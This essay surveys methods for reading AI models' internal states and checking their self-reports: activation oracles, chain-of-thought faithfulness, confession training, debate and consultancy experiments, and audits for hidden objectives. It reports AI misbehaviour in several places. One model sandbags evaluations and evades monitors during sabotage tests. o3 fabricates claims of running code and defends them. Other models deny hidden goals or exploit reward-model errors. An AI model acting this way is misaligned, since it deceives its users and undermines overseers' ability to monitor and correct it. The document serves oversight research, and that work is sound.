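Researchers can read some of a model's internal state with a linear probe, a formula that weights the numbers in an activation to predict one property, such as whether a statement is true. Each property needs its own probe and labelled examples, so readers who want to ask any question they like need a more flexible tool.

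### Training a second model to read activations

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) proposed training a language model, the decoder, to answer open-ended questions about activations. They gave a target model an instruction, such as one to talk like a pirate, and recorded its activations as it processed a conversation. They then paired the activations with questions, such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and their answers, and trained the decoder to produce the answers. The dataset had 16,732 examples. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for interpreting models, another language model wrote the instructions, questions and answers.

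In some examples the decoder received activations only from the part of the conversation after the instructions, so it could not recover the word "pirate" from the activations at that word. It had to detect the instruction from its effects on how the model processed later text.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on a wider range of tasks. They added yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a review was positive, and had the decoder predict up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) before or after the ones whose activations it received. The full training set had about a million examples.

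To ask such an oracle a question, a researcher writes a prompt with a placeholder for each activation, followed by the question. The oracle processes the prompt through its first two layers, which gives each placeholder an activation **h** of its own. The program then adds the target's activation **v**, rescaled to the same length as **h**:

**h**′ = **h** + ‖**h**‖ × **v**/‖**v**‖

The oracle continues from there and writes an answer in English.

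The most demanding tests used models that had to conceal information. One test used 20 models that other researchers had trained to help users guess a secret word without stating it. The word did not appear in the text the models processed, so an oracle could not copy it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. In another test, models had to follow a coded instruction without revealing it, and the oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

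These results show that decoded answers can contain information from the state that the text does not reveal, but they also show how often the answers are wrong. Karvonen and colleagues warn that they did not train their oracles to express uncertainty, so the oracles often answer even when confidence is low. They add that the method gives up "the ability to drill down into mechanisms". A reader can ask another question but can't inspect the steps that led from the activations to the answer.

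### The control for guessing

A decoder is itself a language model with a great deal of general knowledge. If the target model reads "the United States" and the decoder correctly names the dollar as the currency, the decoder may have found "dollar" in the activations, or it may have found only "the United States" and supplied the currency from its own knowledge.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, first tested whether the answers reflect the underlying state by giving an ordinary copy of the model the original text instead of the activations and asking it the same questions. This copy did as well as the LatentQA decoder on a set of factual questions that earlier studies had used to evaluate decoders.

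They then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and had a language model answer from the reconstruction alone. When the reconstruction used activations from every word, this method matched or beat the decoder on most of the six categories of question. The activations therefore contained enough of the text for a decoder to succeed by recovering the words and guessing the answer from them.

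A better control gives the target model knowledge that the decoder lacks. Li and colleagues trained target models on biographies of invented people, including each person's country and favourite food, and then gave them text that mentioned a person but left out those facts. A decoder that had only the person's name could do no better than chance. The table gives average accuracy across six question categories for versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model.

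| What the questions were about | LatentQA decoder | Model given only the text |
|---|---:|---:|
| Real-world facts | 64% | 64% |
| Invented people whose details fit their names | 33% | 15% |
| Invented people with shuffled details | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Invented people with invented details | 0% | 0% |

When the details fitted the names, a decoder could often guess a person's country. Li and colleagues attribute its lead over the text-only model partly to its training in giving short answers, since they counted an answer only if it appeared in the first 20 tokens. Shuffling the details removed most of its success. When the decoder was given activations from the model that had learned the shuffled details, its answers matched the original details better than the shuffled ones. It was reporting what it expected of someone with that name, not what the target model had learned.

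They also reversed the control by teaching the invented facts to the decoder instead of the target. A decoder that reported only the target's knowledge should have scored zero, but this one gave the "right" answer between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the category. Each category had at most ten possible answers, so a random guess would succeed at least 10% of the time, but the higher scores suggest that the decoder was using its own knowledge.

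The zero for invented details is only weak evidence against the decoder, because it would have had to produce names it had never seen. The shuffled version is a fairer test because it used familiar countries and foods. But failing that test could mean either that the decoder ignores the activations or that the activations don't contain the answer. They may not contain it because a model may recall someone's favourite food only when a question about food prompts it to.

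Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test with familiar answers in shuffled combinations. For the openly available models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full training set. An oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, although the wider training did not clearly help. The openly available target models were right more than 80% of the time when the researchers asked them the same kind of question directly. If a model has no reason to hide a fact, asking it directly can work much better than decoding its activations.

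### What later oracles improved

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) tests the published oracles on new problems. Many answers were too vague to disprove, and when the researchers pressed for specifics, the oracles confidently made things up. Many apparent successes came from the oracle recovering nearby text and paraphrasing it, the same explanation Li and colleagues had identified.

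The training questions were part of the problem. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) argue that LatentQA's questions were about details of the prompt that the activations might no longer contain, which could teach an oracle to guess. They instead split passages of a model's written reasoning in two and asked about the second part using activations from the first. Each question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. This change improved their overall score more than any other.

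Together, the changes raised that score from 0.244 to 0.435, on a scale where 0 is chance. At first, the new questions led the oracle to invent more details, because it had started making more specific claims. Later changes raised the score for avoiding invented details from 68.8% to 84.6%. Bauer and colleagues still say that their oracles "hallucinate frequently", and that reading the model's written reasoning would often give the same insight.

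They also found that some oracles had more information than their answers revealed. One tended to answer "No" to every yes-or-no question, so on a test of whether a model was flattering its user, it was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. But it gave "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was correct than when "No" was, a difference readers can't see from the answer alone. By comparing these probabilities, someone could pick the flattering case from a random pair 83% of the time.

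An oracle can also answer "no" because it can't express the concept it was asked about. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can put into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles that fail on particular concepts. If an operator asked such an oracle whether the reporter suspected a faulty sensor, a "no" could mean either that the reporter had no suspicion or that the oracle couldn't express it.

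Asking the same question several times can reduce invented answers. Bauer and colleagues had an oracle give ten answers to each question about a secret word, and kept an answer only when at least eight agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the questions still had an answer. Out of 100 questions, that leaves about 18 correct answers and one wrong one, and discards roughly 28 answers that would have been correct. This is reasonable for an auditor who can investigate only a few leads, but not for an operator who needs an answer about a particular valve.

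### What models report about themselves

Most readers will ask the machine directly instead of using a program or a decoder. A language model can answer almost any question about itself, but its answer may not describe what happened inside it.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the approximate size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. The model was right about the sum and wrong about its own method. It had presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations and to do addition in another way. (The tracing uses a simplified stand-in for the model, so the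 researchers' account is an approximation too.)

Reasoning models write out intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer, but this text often omits things that influenced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%.

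This design is useful because it gave the researchers evidence of the influence that did not depend on the model's account. However, it counts only omissions, and a model that doesn't mention a hint hasn't necessarily invented a reason. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past monitors during sabotage tasks.

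OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitors. It also says that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor, and that there was no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. But the decrease may extend beyond tests with such instructions, since the model's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports decreases on OpenAI's standard evaluations. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought.

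Self-reports can still be informative. Karvonen and colleagues cite work in which models could sometimes detect and describe a concept that researchers had inserted into their activations, and other work in which models learned to explain their own computations better than a different model could. Anthropic also tested ways of getting honest answers from models that state things they believe to be false. The most effective were training on general examples that discourage deception and using prompts that encourage honesty.

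OpenAI's method of training models to confess gives some idea of how much a reader can rely on an admission. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives the results of five tests for made-up facts. The model made something up and admitted it in 39.2% of cases, and did so without admitting it in 2.9%, so it admitted about 93% of its inventions. In another 11% of cases it confessed to inventing something when it had not, so more than one confession in five was false. The article adds that a model will not confess to a mistake it doesn't recognise.

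### What cross-examination can and cannot expose

Supporters of drill-down access can argue that a reader doesn't have to trust any single answer. Lawyers ask witnesses many questions because a false story is harder to keep consistent than a true one, and the same might be true of a machine's answers.

Suppose a reporter invents its answers, and one invention in ten contradicts an earlier answer or something the operator already knows. Its chance of answering 20 questions without a contradiction is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If an honest reporter never contradicts itself, 20 consistent answers multiply the odds that the reporter is honest by about eight.

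If the reporter is reading yesterday's log by mistake, its answers will agree with each other just as they would if it were reading today's. The operator can't tell from that agreement which log it is using, no matter how many questions it answers. Cross-examination exposes falsehoods that conflict with one another, but a single mistake at the source may not produce any conflict.

Questions can even produce new falsehoods. Transluce, an AI research organisation, reported in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025) that an early version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code, although it had no tool for doing so, and defended the claim when users questioned it. In one conversation, the model gave a number that it said it had tested and found to be prime. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, the model blamed a copying mistake.

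As the user asked more questions, the model's story about a program that had never run became more detailed. Arithmetic exposed the first error, and the user could do it without the model's help.

Transluce suggested that models like o3 may make up explanations of their earlier answers partly because they lose access to their reasoning. These models write a chain of thought before each reply, and the system discards it before the next turn. When a user asks how the model reached its previous answer, it has to either admit that it no longer has the reasoning or produce something plausible. A designer of drill-down access could remove this obstacle by keeping the reasoning and letting the model consult it, although the reasoning may leave out what influenced the answer.

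A true but evasive answer can survive cross-examination too, because no later truthful answer will contradict it. The operator at valve 800 could also get any number of accurate answers about test results without learning of the change of sensor. Each accurate answer is evidence about how the reporter handles that kind of question, but not about a subject nobody has raised.

### Checking answers against the state

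A reader with independent access to the state can check some of the answers. This gives drill-down access to a machine an advantage over questioning a human witness, whose memory nobody else can inspect. An operator who doubts a reply about valve 613 can look up the entry in today's log, and would then also find that the reporter had been reading yesterday's log.

A few random checks can detect a reporter that often makes things up, but detecting one that is rarely wrong takes many more. If 300 of 1,024 answers are wrong, checking nine at random gives a better than 95% chance of finding at least one error. If only ten are wrong, a 95% chance requires about 264 checks, more than a quarter of the total.

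An operator who cares about one valve can skip the sampling and check that valve. This is easiest if the reporter cites the log entry behind each answer. Google users rarely open the sources linked in AI summaries, so many people probably won't follow the reference. But a program could compare every cited entry with the reply, and developers could run the same comparison during training.

Activations have no entry to look up, so researchers use less direct checks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some descriptions by intervening in the model. They had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of the activation at the end of that line suggested the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation.

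When the intervention was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time and sometimes produced odd sentences. The result is still much better evidence than another fluent description, because if the plan were invented, the intervention would be unlikely to change the poem in the predicted way.

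Researchers could also use a description to find evidence outside the model. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in another language. Anyone could read those examples without the decoder.

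Decoders can in turn help check what a model reports. *Telling FIBS* (2026) used models with hidden goals that they falsely denied when asked. An activation oracle without access to the text scored the activations behind these denials and behind honest answers on other matters. A randomly chosen lie scored higher than a randomly chosen honest answer 80% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. This difference in scores did not depend on catching the model in a contradiction.

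The researchers had built the lies into these models, so they could tell which answers were false. An auditor with a new model wouldn't know this, and would still have to choose what score should trigger an alarm. If only one answer in 1,000 is a lie, and the alarm catches 90% of lies but wrongly flags 5% of honest answers, about 98% of the answers it flags will be honest.

The check also has to be independent. Activation oracles start as copies of the model they examine, and the ones that uncovered secret words started from a version without the secret. An auditor may not have such a version if the unwanted behaviour emerged early in training, and an oracle copied from the flawed model might share the flaw it is supposed to detect.

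At the plant, the log is a more independent check than this, but only on what it records. An operator who compared the reporter's answer about valve 800 with the results table would find "pass" in both, even though the valve leaks too much for the line.

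## Having the system or a second party raise what the reader has not asked

The operator at valve 800 never asks about the sensor, but the system could suggest the question or volunteer the fact. A second person or program with access to the record could also object when the reporter leaves the fact out. This is the main reply to the objection that readers can't ask about what they don't know is missing. It still depends on the system or the second party recognising that the missing fact matters.

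### Suggested questions in a planning task

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for people who have to choose between goals they can't all meet. A conventional planning program works out which goals conflict, and a language model translates between ordinary English and the program's formal language. In a pilot, people without planning expertise often struggled to think of questions and asked only a narrow range. The researchers therefore added a question suggester, a language model that generates one to three questions based on the current plan and displays them as buttons.

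In the main study, 131 people had 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon. They chose from 19 goals with 224 conflicts between them. Each goal was worth a set number of points, and the best possible total was 27. One group used the chat, where they could click a suggestion or type a question. The other group chose from a fixed menu of question types.

People with the chat asked 61.7% of their questions using the suggestion buttons. But the two groups planned about equally well, averaging 20.8 points with the chat and 20.5 with the menu. The true difference could plausibly be from about 1.2 points in the menu's favour to 1.8 in the chat's. People with the chat still rated the explanations as more helpful. No group had the chat without the suggestions, so the study can't show what the suggestions contributed.

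The suggester had no information about how many points each goal was worth. It often suggested asking whether any more goals would fit without giving up the current ones. That question is useful whatever a person values, because adding such a goal never lowers the score. A plant could offer a button for a similar question, "Did anything change during the inspection that affects what these results mean?" The button would help the operator at valve 800 without the designers having to guess that anyone depends on that valve.

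General questions like this are no longer enough once the user has to give up one goal to add another, because which trade-off to ask about then depends on the points. The participants could also see all 19 goals from the start. They needed help finding conflicts between goals they already knew about, which is easier to provide than a prompt about something they have never considered.

### Question lists for patients

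Doctors have tested suggested questions for much longer. A question prompt list is a sheet of questions that patients read before an appointment and can choose from. Such a list could have given Nadine Montgomery a specific question like "Could my baby's size cause problems during the birth?", the kind her obstetrician said she never asked.

*Interventions before healthcare consultations for helping patients get the information they require* (Kinnersley et al., 2007), a Cochrane review, covered 33 randomised trials with 8,244 patients. Most trials used written lists or coaching, in which someone helps the patient think of questions. Patients who had this help asked about 0.27 standard deviations more questions. If question counts roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen patient with help would ask more questions than a randomly chosen patient without it about 58% of the time.

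The effect on satisfaction was smaller still (0.09 standard deviations), and there was no clear gain in what patients knew. Cochrane concluded that the benefits were limited and suggested that researchers study whether the quality of the questions improves, which matters more than their number for the operator at valve 800.

Later reviews suggest that handing over a list may not be enough. *Effectiveness of question prompt list interventions for patients with cancer* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined 14 trials. In the nine that counted questions, the average increase was 0.24 standard deviations, with a plausible range from zero to 0.48. Leaving out any one of six trials changed whether the result was statistically significant. Lists that came with instructions had a significant effect (0.31), while lists alone did not. This doesn't prove that the instructions made the difference,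 because the review did not report a direct test between the two.

Some researchers explained the question list or asked patients to pick out questions in advance, and some doctors encouraged patients to use it. *Question prompt lists in health consultations* also found evidence that lists work when the doctor endorses them and patients receive them just before the visit. This fits the point in *Montgomery* that most patients feel at least somewhat intimidated by doctors. Some patients may already have a question in mind and need encouragement to ask it.

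Question lists can also change what people talk about. In a French trial in the review by Han and colleagues, 142 people with advanced cancer received either usual care or a booklet of 112 questions, which their doctors invited them to use. Those with the booklet asked more questions, and the booklet significantly affected discussion of prognosis and the end of life. People with advanced cancer have presumably already thought about dying, so the booklet may have made the subject easier to raise rather than bringing it to mind for the first time.

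The evidence that patients benefit is weak. Han and colleagues found no significant effect on satisfaction and a slight increase in anxiety (0.12 standard deviations), although that result also depended on individual trials. *Psychosocial Care for Adult Cancer Patients*, a set of Italian clinical guidelines, cites a review in which two of four trials found that patients remembered more when the doctor endorsed the list. The guidelines still recommend the lists, which is reasonable because they are so cheap.

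Someone has to write the questions, and for these lists it was fairly clear who would read them. The lists drew on advice from experts and patients and on earlier lists, and often came in separate versions for people with breast cancer, people facing surgery and people in palliative care. Patients with the same disease share many concerns, but readers of the plant's record may have little in common, and nobody has decades of experience with what they tend to overlook.

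### Volunteering a gap without deciding for the reader

Instead of suggesting a question, a system could raise the missing fact itself. Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI agents should sometimes do this, because people often make progress only after someone points out a possibility they had not considered. They surveyed existing designs and found that most systems anticipate needs, carry out tasks or ask for clarification within a task that someone has already defined. Few address considerations missing from that definition.

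They also argue that an agent with a weak understanding of a situation may explore or make a tentative suggestion, but should not take a step that is hard to reverse. Their model separates how well the agent understands the situation from its "commitment", meaning how strongly its action shapes what happens next and how hard it is to undo. They call a strong action based on a poor understanding "epistemic overreach".

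Four requirements follow from this:

- The less an agent understands, the easier its actions must be to undo.
- Its actions must not hide uncertainty or contrary evidence.
- It must be able to hold back or stop when there are signs that its understanding is failing.
- Its uncertainty must change what it does. Adding a disclaimer afterwards is not enough.

At the plant, the reporter could mention the new sensor, ask how large a leak the line can tolerate, recommend waiting, or lock the valve. It has good evidence that the sensor changed but none about the operator's line. Under these requirements, it could mention the sensor or ask about the line. Locking the valve would go too far, because most lines might tolerate the leak.

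Operators who see a mostly irrelevant prompt every day, even a mild one, may learn to dismiss it before it matters. Suppose a leak that the new sensor can miss would harm only one in 50 of the lines that depend on valves 513 to 1,024. If the reporter mentions the sensor to every operator who asks about one of these valves, the prompt is irrelevant 49 times out of 50.

A better prompt might be "A pass on this valve rules out only leaks of 10 millilitres a minute or more. Is that enough for your line?" The operator learns the test's limit and can reply with the missing goal. The reporter only has to recognise that some operators could need a tighter limit, which is much easier than guessing which operator is asking. This resembles the chat that told people when their question went beyond an explanation, except that here the operator's question seemed to have a complete answer.

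Kaur and colleagues make a conceptual argument and report no experiment. They leave open how an agent could represent a gap it has not recognised, which is the hardest part. A reporter that has never connected a change of sensor with the meaning of "pass" cannot tell the reader that one affects the other, however carefully its designers limit its commitment.

### Letting an opponent choose what to open

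A plant could give a rival system a reason to look for problems in the reporter's answers, instead of relying on the reporter to raise them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a human judge decides which has the better case. Developers reward each system for winning, so each has a reason to expose the weakest part of the other's argument.

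The judge can then decide without reading the full log. Suppose the operator asks, "Is valve 800 tight enough for a line that can tolerate a leak of 5 millilitres a minute?" The reporter says yes because the valve passed. An opponent with access to the log points to the entry about the new sensor. The reporter replies that the new sensor is sensitive enough. The opponent then opens the sensor's specification, which gives a detection limit of 10 millilitres a minute, and the operator can see that a pass doesn't settle the question.

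The operator has read two entries without having to think of asking for either. In the Index problem, the reader has to name the bit that matters, but in a debate the opponent can name it.

The saving is larger when an argument has many layers. If a conclusion rests on ten claims, each of those on ten more, and each of those on another ten, it depends on 1,000 basic facts. An opponent who believes one of those facts is false can challenge a single claim at each level, so after three challenges the judge has one fact to check.

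Irving and colleagues described the potential gain by analogy with complexity theory. A judge with limited time who examines an answer alone can handle problems in the class NP, which have solutions that are quick to check. If both debaters play perfectly, the same judge can handle problems in PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is a much larger class. PSPACE includes working out which player can force a win in many games, where checking one line of play is not enough. The result assumes that the judge settles the last, simplest dispute correctly.

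A real opponent can win with a misleading argument. If it is rewarded for persuading the operator to keep the line shut, it will argue for that even when the valve is sound, perhaps by exaggerating the importance of the changed batteries. The reporter can answer that batteries don't affect the test, but the operator still has to judge who is right. An opponent also can't raise a fact that isn't in the record. If the technician had changed the sensor without logging it, both sides would argue from the same incomplete log.

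Debate also exposes an omission only if the omitted fact affects the answer to the question. If the operator asks "Did valve 800 pass?", the correct answer is "yes" and an honest opponent has nothing to dispute. The opponent can use the sensor to challenge an answer only if the question includes the decision or the limit of 5 millilitres a minute. An opponent can therefore find facts that bear on the operator's goal, but the operator has to state that goal first.

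### One adviser who may be wrong

Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a judge hears from a single adviser. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025), consultancy differs from "propaganda" only in that the judge can ask follow-up questions. In the usual setup, the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. Consultancy is therefore a fairly close test of letting readers question a machine that may be misleading them.

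Michael and colleagues (2023) tested both methods with human experts in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Judges answered questions about a passage that only the experts could read and quote. They were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, although they could question the consultant. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many consultancy errors happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent who has read the passage can quote that evidence, so the judge doesn't have to suspect that it exists and ask about it.

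*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) replaced the human experts with language models. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate, compared with 60% when they answered without help or access to the passage. Stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often whether or not the consultants were right.

In both experiments, the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Other researchers found that without this advantage, debate often does no better than letting judges answer alone. This supports giving the opponent access to the underlying state. A second language model that saw only the reporter's summary could criticise its wording but could not point to the log entry about the sensor.

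### Newer experiments with human judges

Outside such experiments, advisers are usually right more than half the time, so the reader faces a different problem. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told 192 people that a language model was correct most of the time but not always. Each person answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, first alone and then again after questioning the model as much as they liked. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model, a version of GPT-3.5, got exactly three of each person's four right when asked directly.

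Participants also received advice on how to question the model, such as asking for specific facts first and testing each answer separately. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's direct answer. The published figures imply that people were right about 82% of the time when the model's direct answer was right. When it was wrong, they were right in 72 of 192 cases (37.5%), below the 50% expected from guessing.

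Recchia and colleagues read the conversations behind those 72 correct answers. In 20 of them, the model simply supported the correct answer this time. In 40, people drew out contradictions or pieced together the right answer from several replies. Cross-examination therefore exposed the error in about one case in five. This helps, but a plant could not rely on it to catch a bad valve.

Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before they asked questions. This simple form of debate had no significant effect on overall accuracy (73% with the arguments and 69% without). In an exploratory analysis, it did help when the model's direct answer was wrong. People who had read both arguments were generally less swayed by the model, which helps them avoid its errors but also makes them more likely to reject its correct answers. The probabilities they gave for their final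 answers were also less accurate.

A full debate did better in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The study collected 507 judgments from people about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The groups were arranged so that about half of each began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, saw two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposite sides, and chose again. In the main debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, and people became more confident. That final accuracy is about what people would score if they always believed an adviser who was wrong half the time.

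The reported gain of 16 percentage points probably overstates the effect of debate. The debate group began below 50%, so its accuracy would likely have improved even if people had just guessed again. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, and with so few, a final score of 57.6% could be due to chance. Two other groups read the same kind of debate before discussing it with others. Across all three groups, about 324 people, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59% after reading. This is better evidence that debate helps, but the gain is closer to 10 points.

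The comparison with consultancy is less reliable. The consultancy percentages are consistent with a group of 80 people, whose final accuracy is not clearly different from that of the debate groups. The debaters also had no hidden text to quote from, so the experiment tests whether two-sided argument corrects mistaken beliefs, but not how much an opponent with access to a record would add.

The plant might want to use another language model as the judge instead of the busy operator. Carro and colleagues tested language models as judges and found mixed results. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The models' training data probably included many of the facts, so the debates gave them less new information than they gave people. The models would not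 have this advantage with a plant's private log.

### Investigators who were not told what to look for

Unlike a debate, which needs a specific question, an audit can begin with a general instruction to look for problems. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective. They then asked four teams, who had no information about the objective or the training, to find concerning behaviour in the model and explain what caused it.

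The objective involved reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers had taught the model that reward models make certain mistakes, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate, and trained it to exploit those mistakes. Someone who asked for a recipe might notice an odd ingredient, but would have no reason to ask about reward models.

Three of the four teams found the objective. They had access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and its training data. They searched the data, tried prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective, and used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features that people can interpret more easily. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

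This is the clearest sign that access to the underlying state can reveal something nobody knew to ask about. The team that failed had roughly the same access as an operator who can learn about a system only through a reporter's written answers. But only one team was in that position, so we can't tell whether it failed because of its limited access or because of differences in skill or luck. The training data also contained documents describing the supposed mistakes of reward models, and there might be no such documents to find if a model had picked up an unwanted objective by accident.

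The teams could also put in far more effort than an operator who is about to open a line. Auditors could examine the record in advance and pass on what they find. That makes sense for a hidden objective, which would concern almost anyone who relies on the model. The sensor case is harder, because an auditor looking for something wrong would see a broken part, a prompt repair and an accurate log entry. That would be a problem only for someone whose line can't tolerate a leak of 10 millilitres a minute.
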